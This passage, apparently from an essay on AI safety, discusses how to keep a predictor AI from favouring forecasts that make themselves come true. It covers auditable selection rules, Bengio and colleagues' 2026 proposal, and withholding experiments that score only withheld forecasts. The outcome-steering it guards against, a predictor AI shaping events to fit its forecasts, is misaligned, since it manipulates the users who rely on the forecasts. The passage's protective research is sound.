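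Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that developers must not choose between versions of the system based on their errors after deployment. If several forecasts would each come true if issued, a separate program selects one using written criteria that outsiders can audit. Heitzig suggests the smallest self-consistent range as one such criterion. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors, and therefore the problem of rival advisers, to future work.

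This approach answers the objection about the wrong world, but it depends on the system being right about hypothetical answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say ensuring this is still an open problem. A withholding experiment could partly check this with the earlier method of asking for two forecasts per user and scoring one in each arm. If the developer also wants to choose between versions, only the results from the withheld arm are safe to use, because choosing by the shown arm would again favour versions that influence outcomes.
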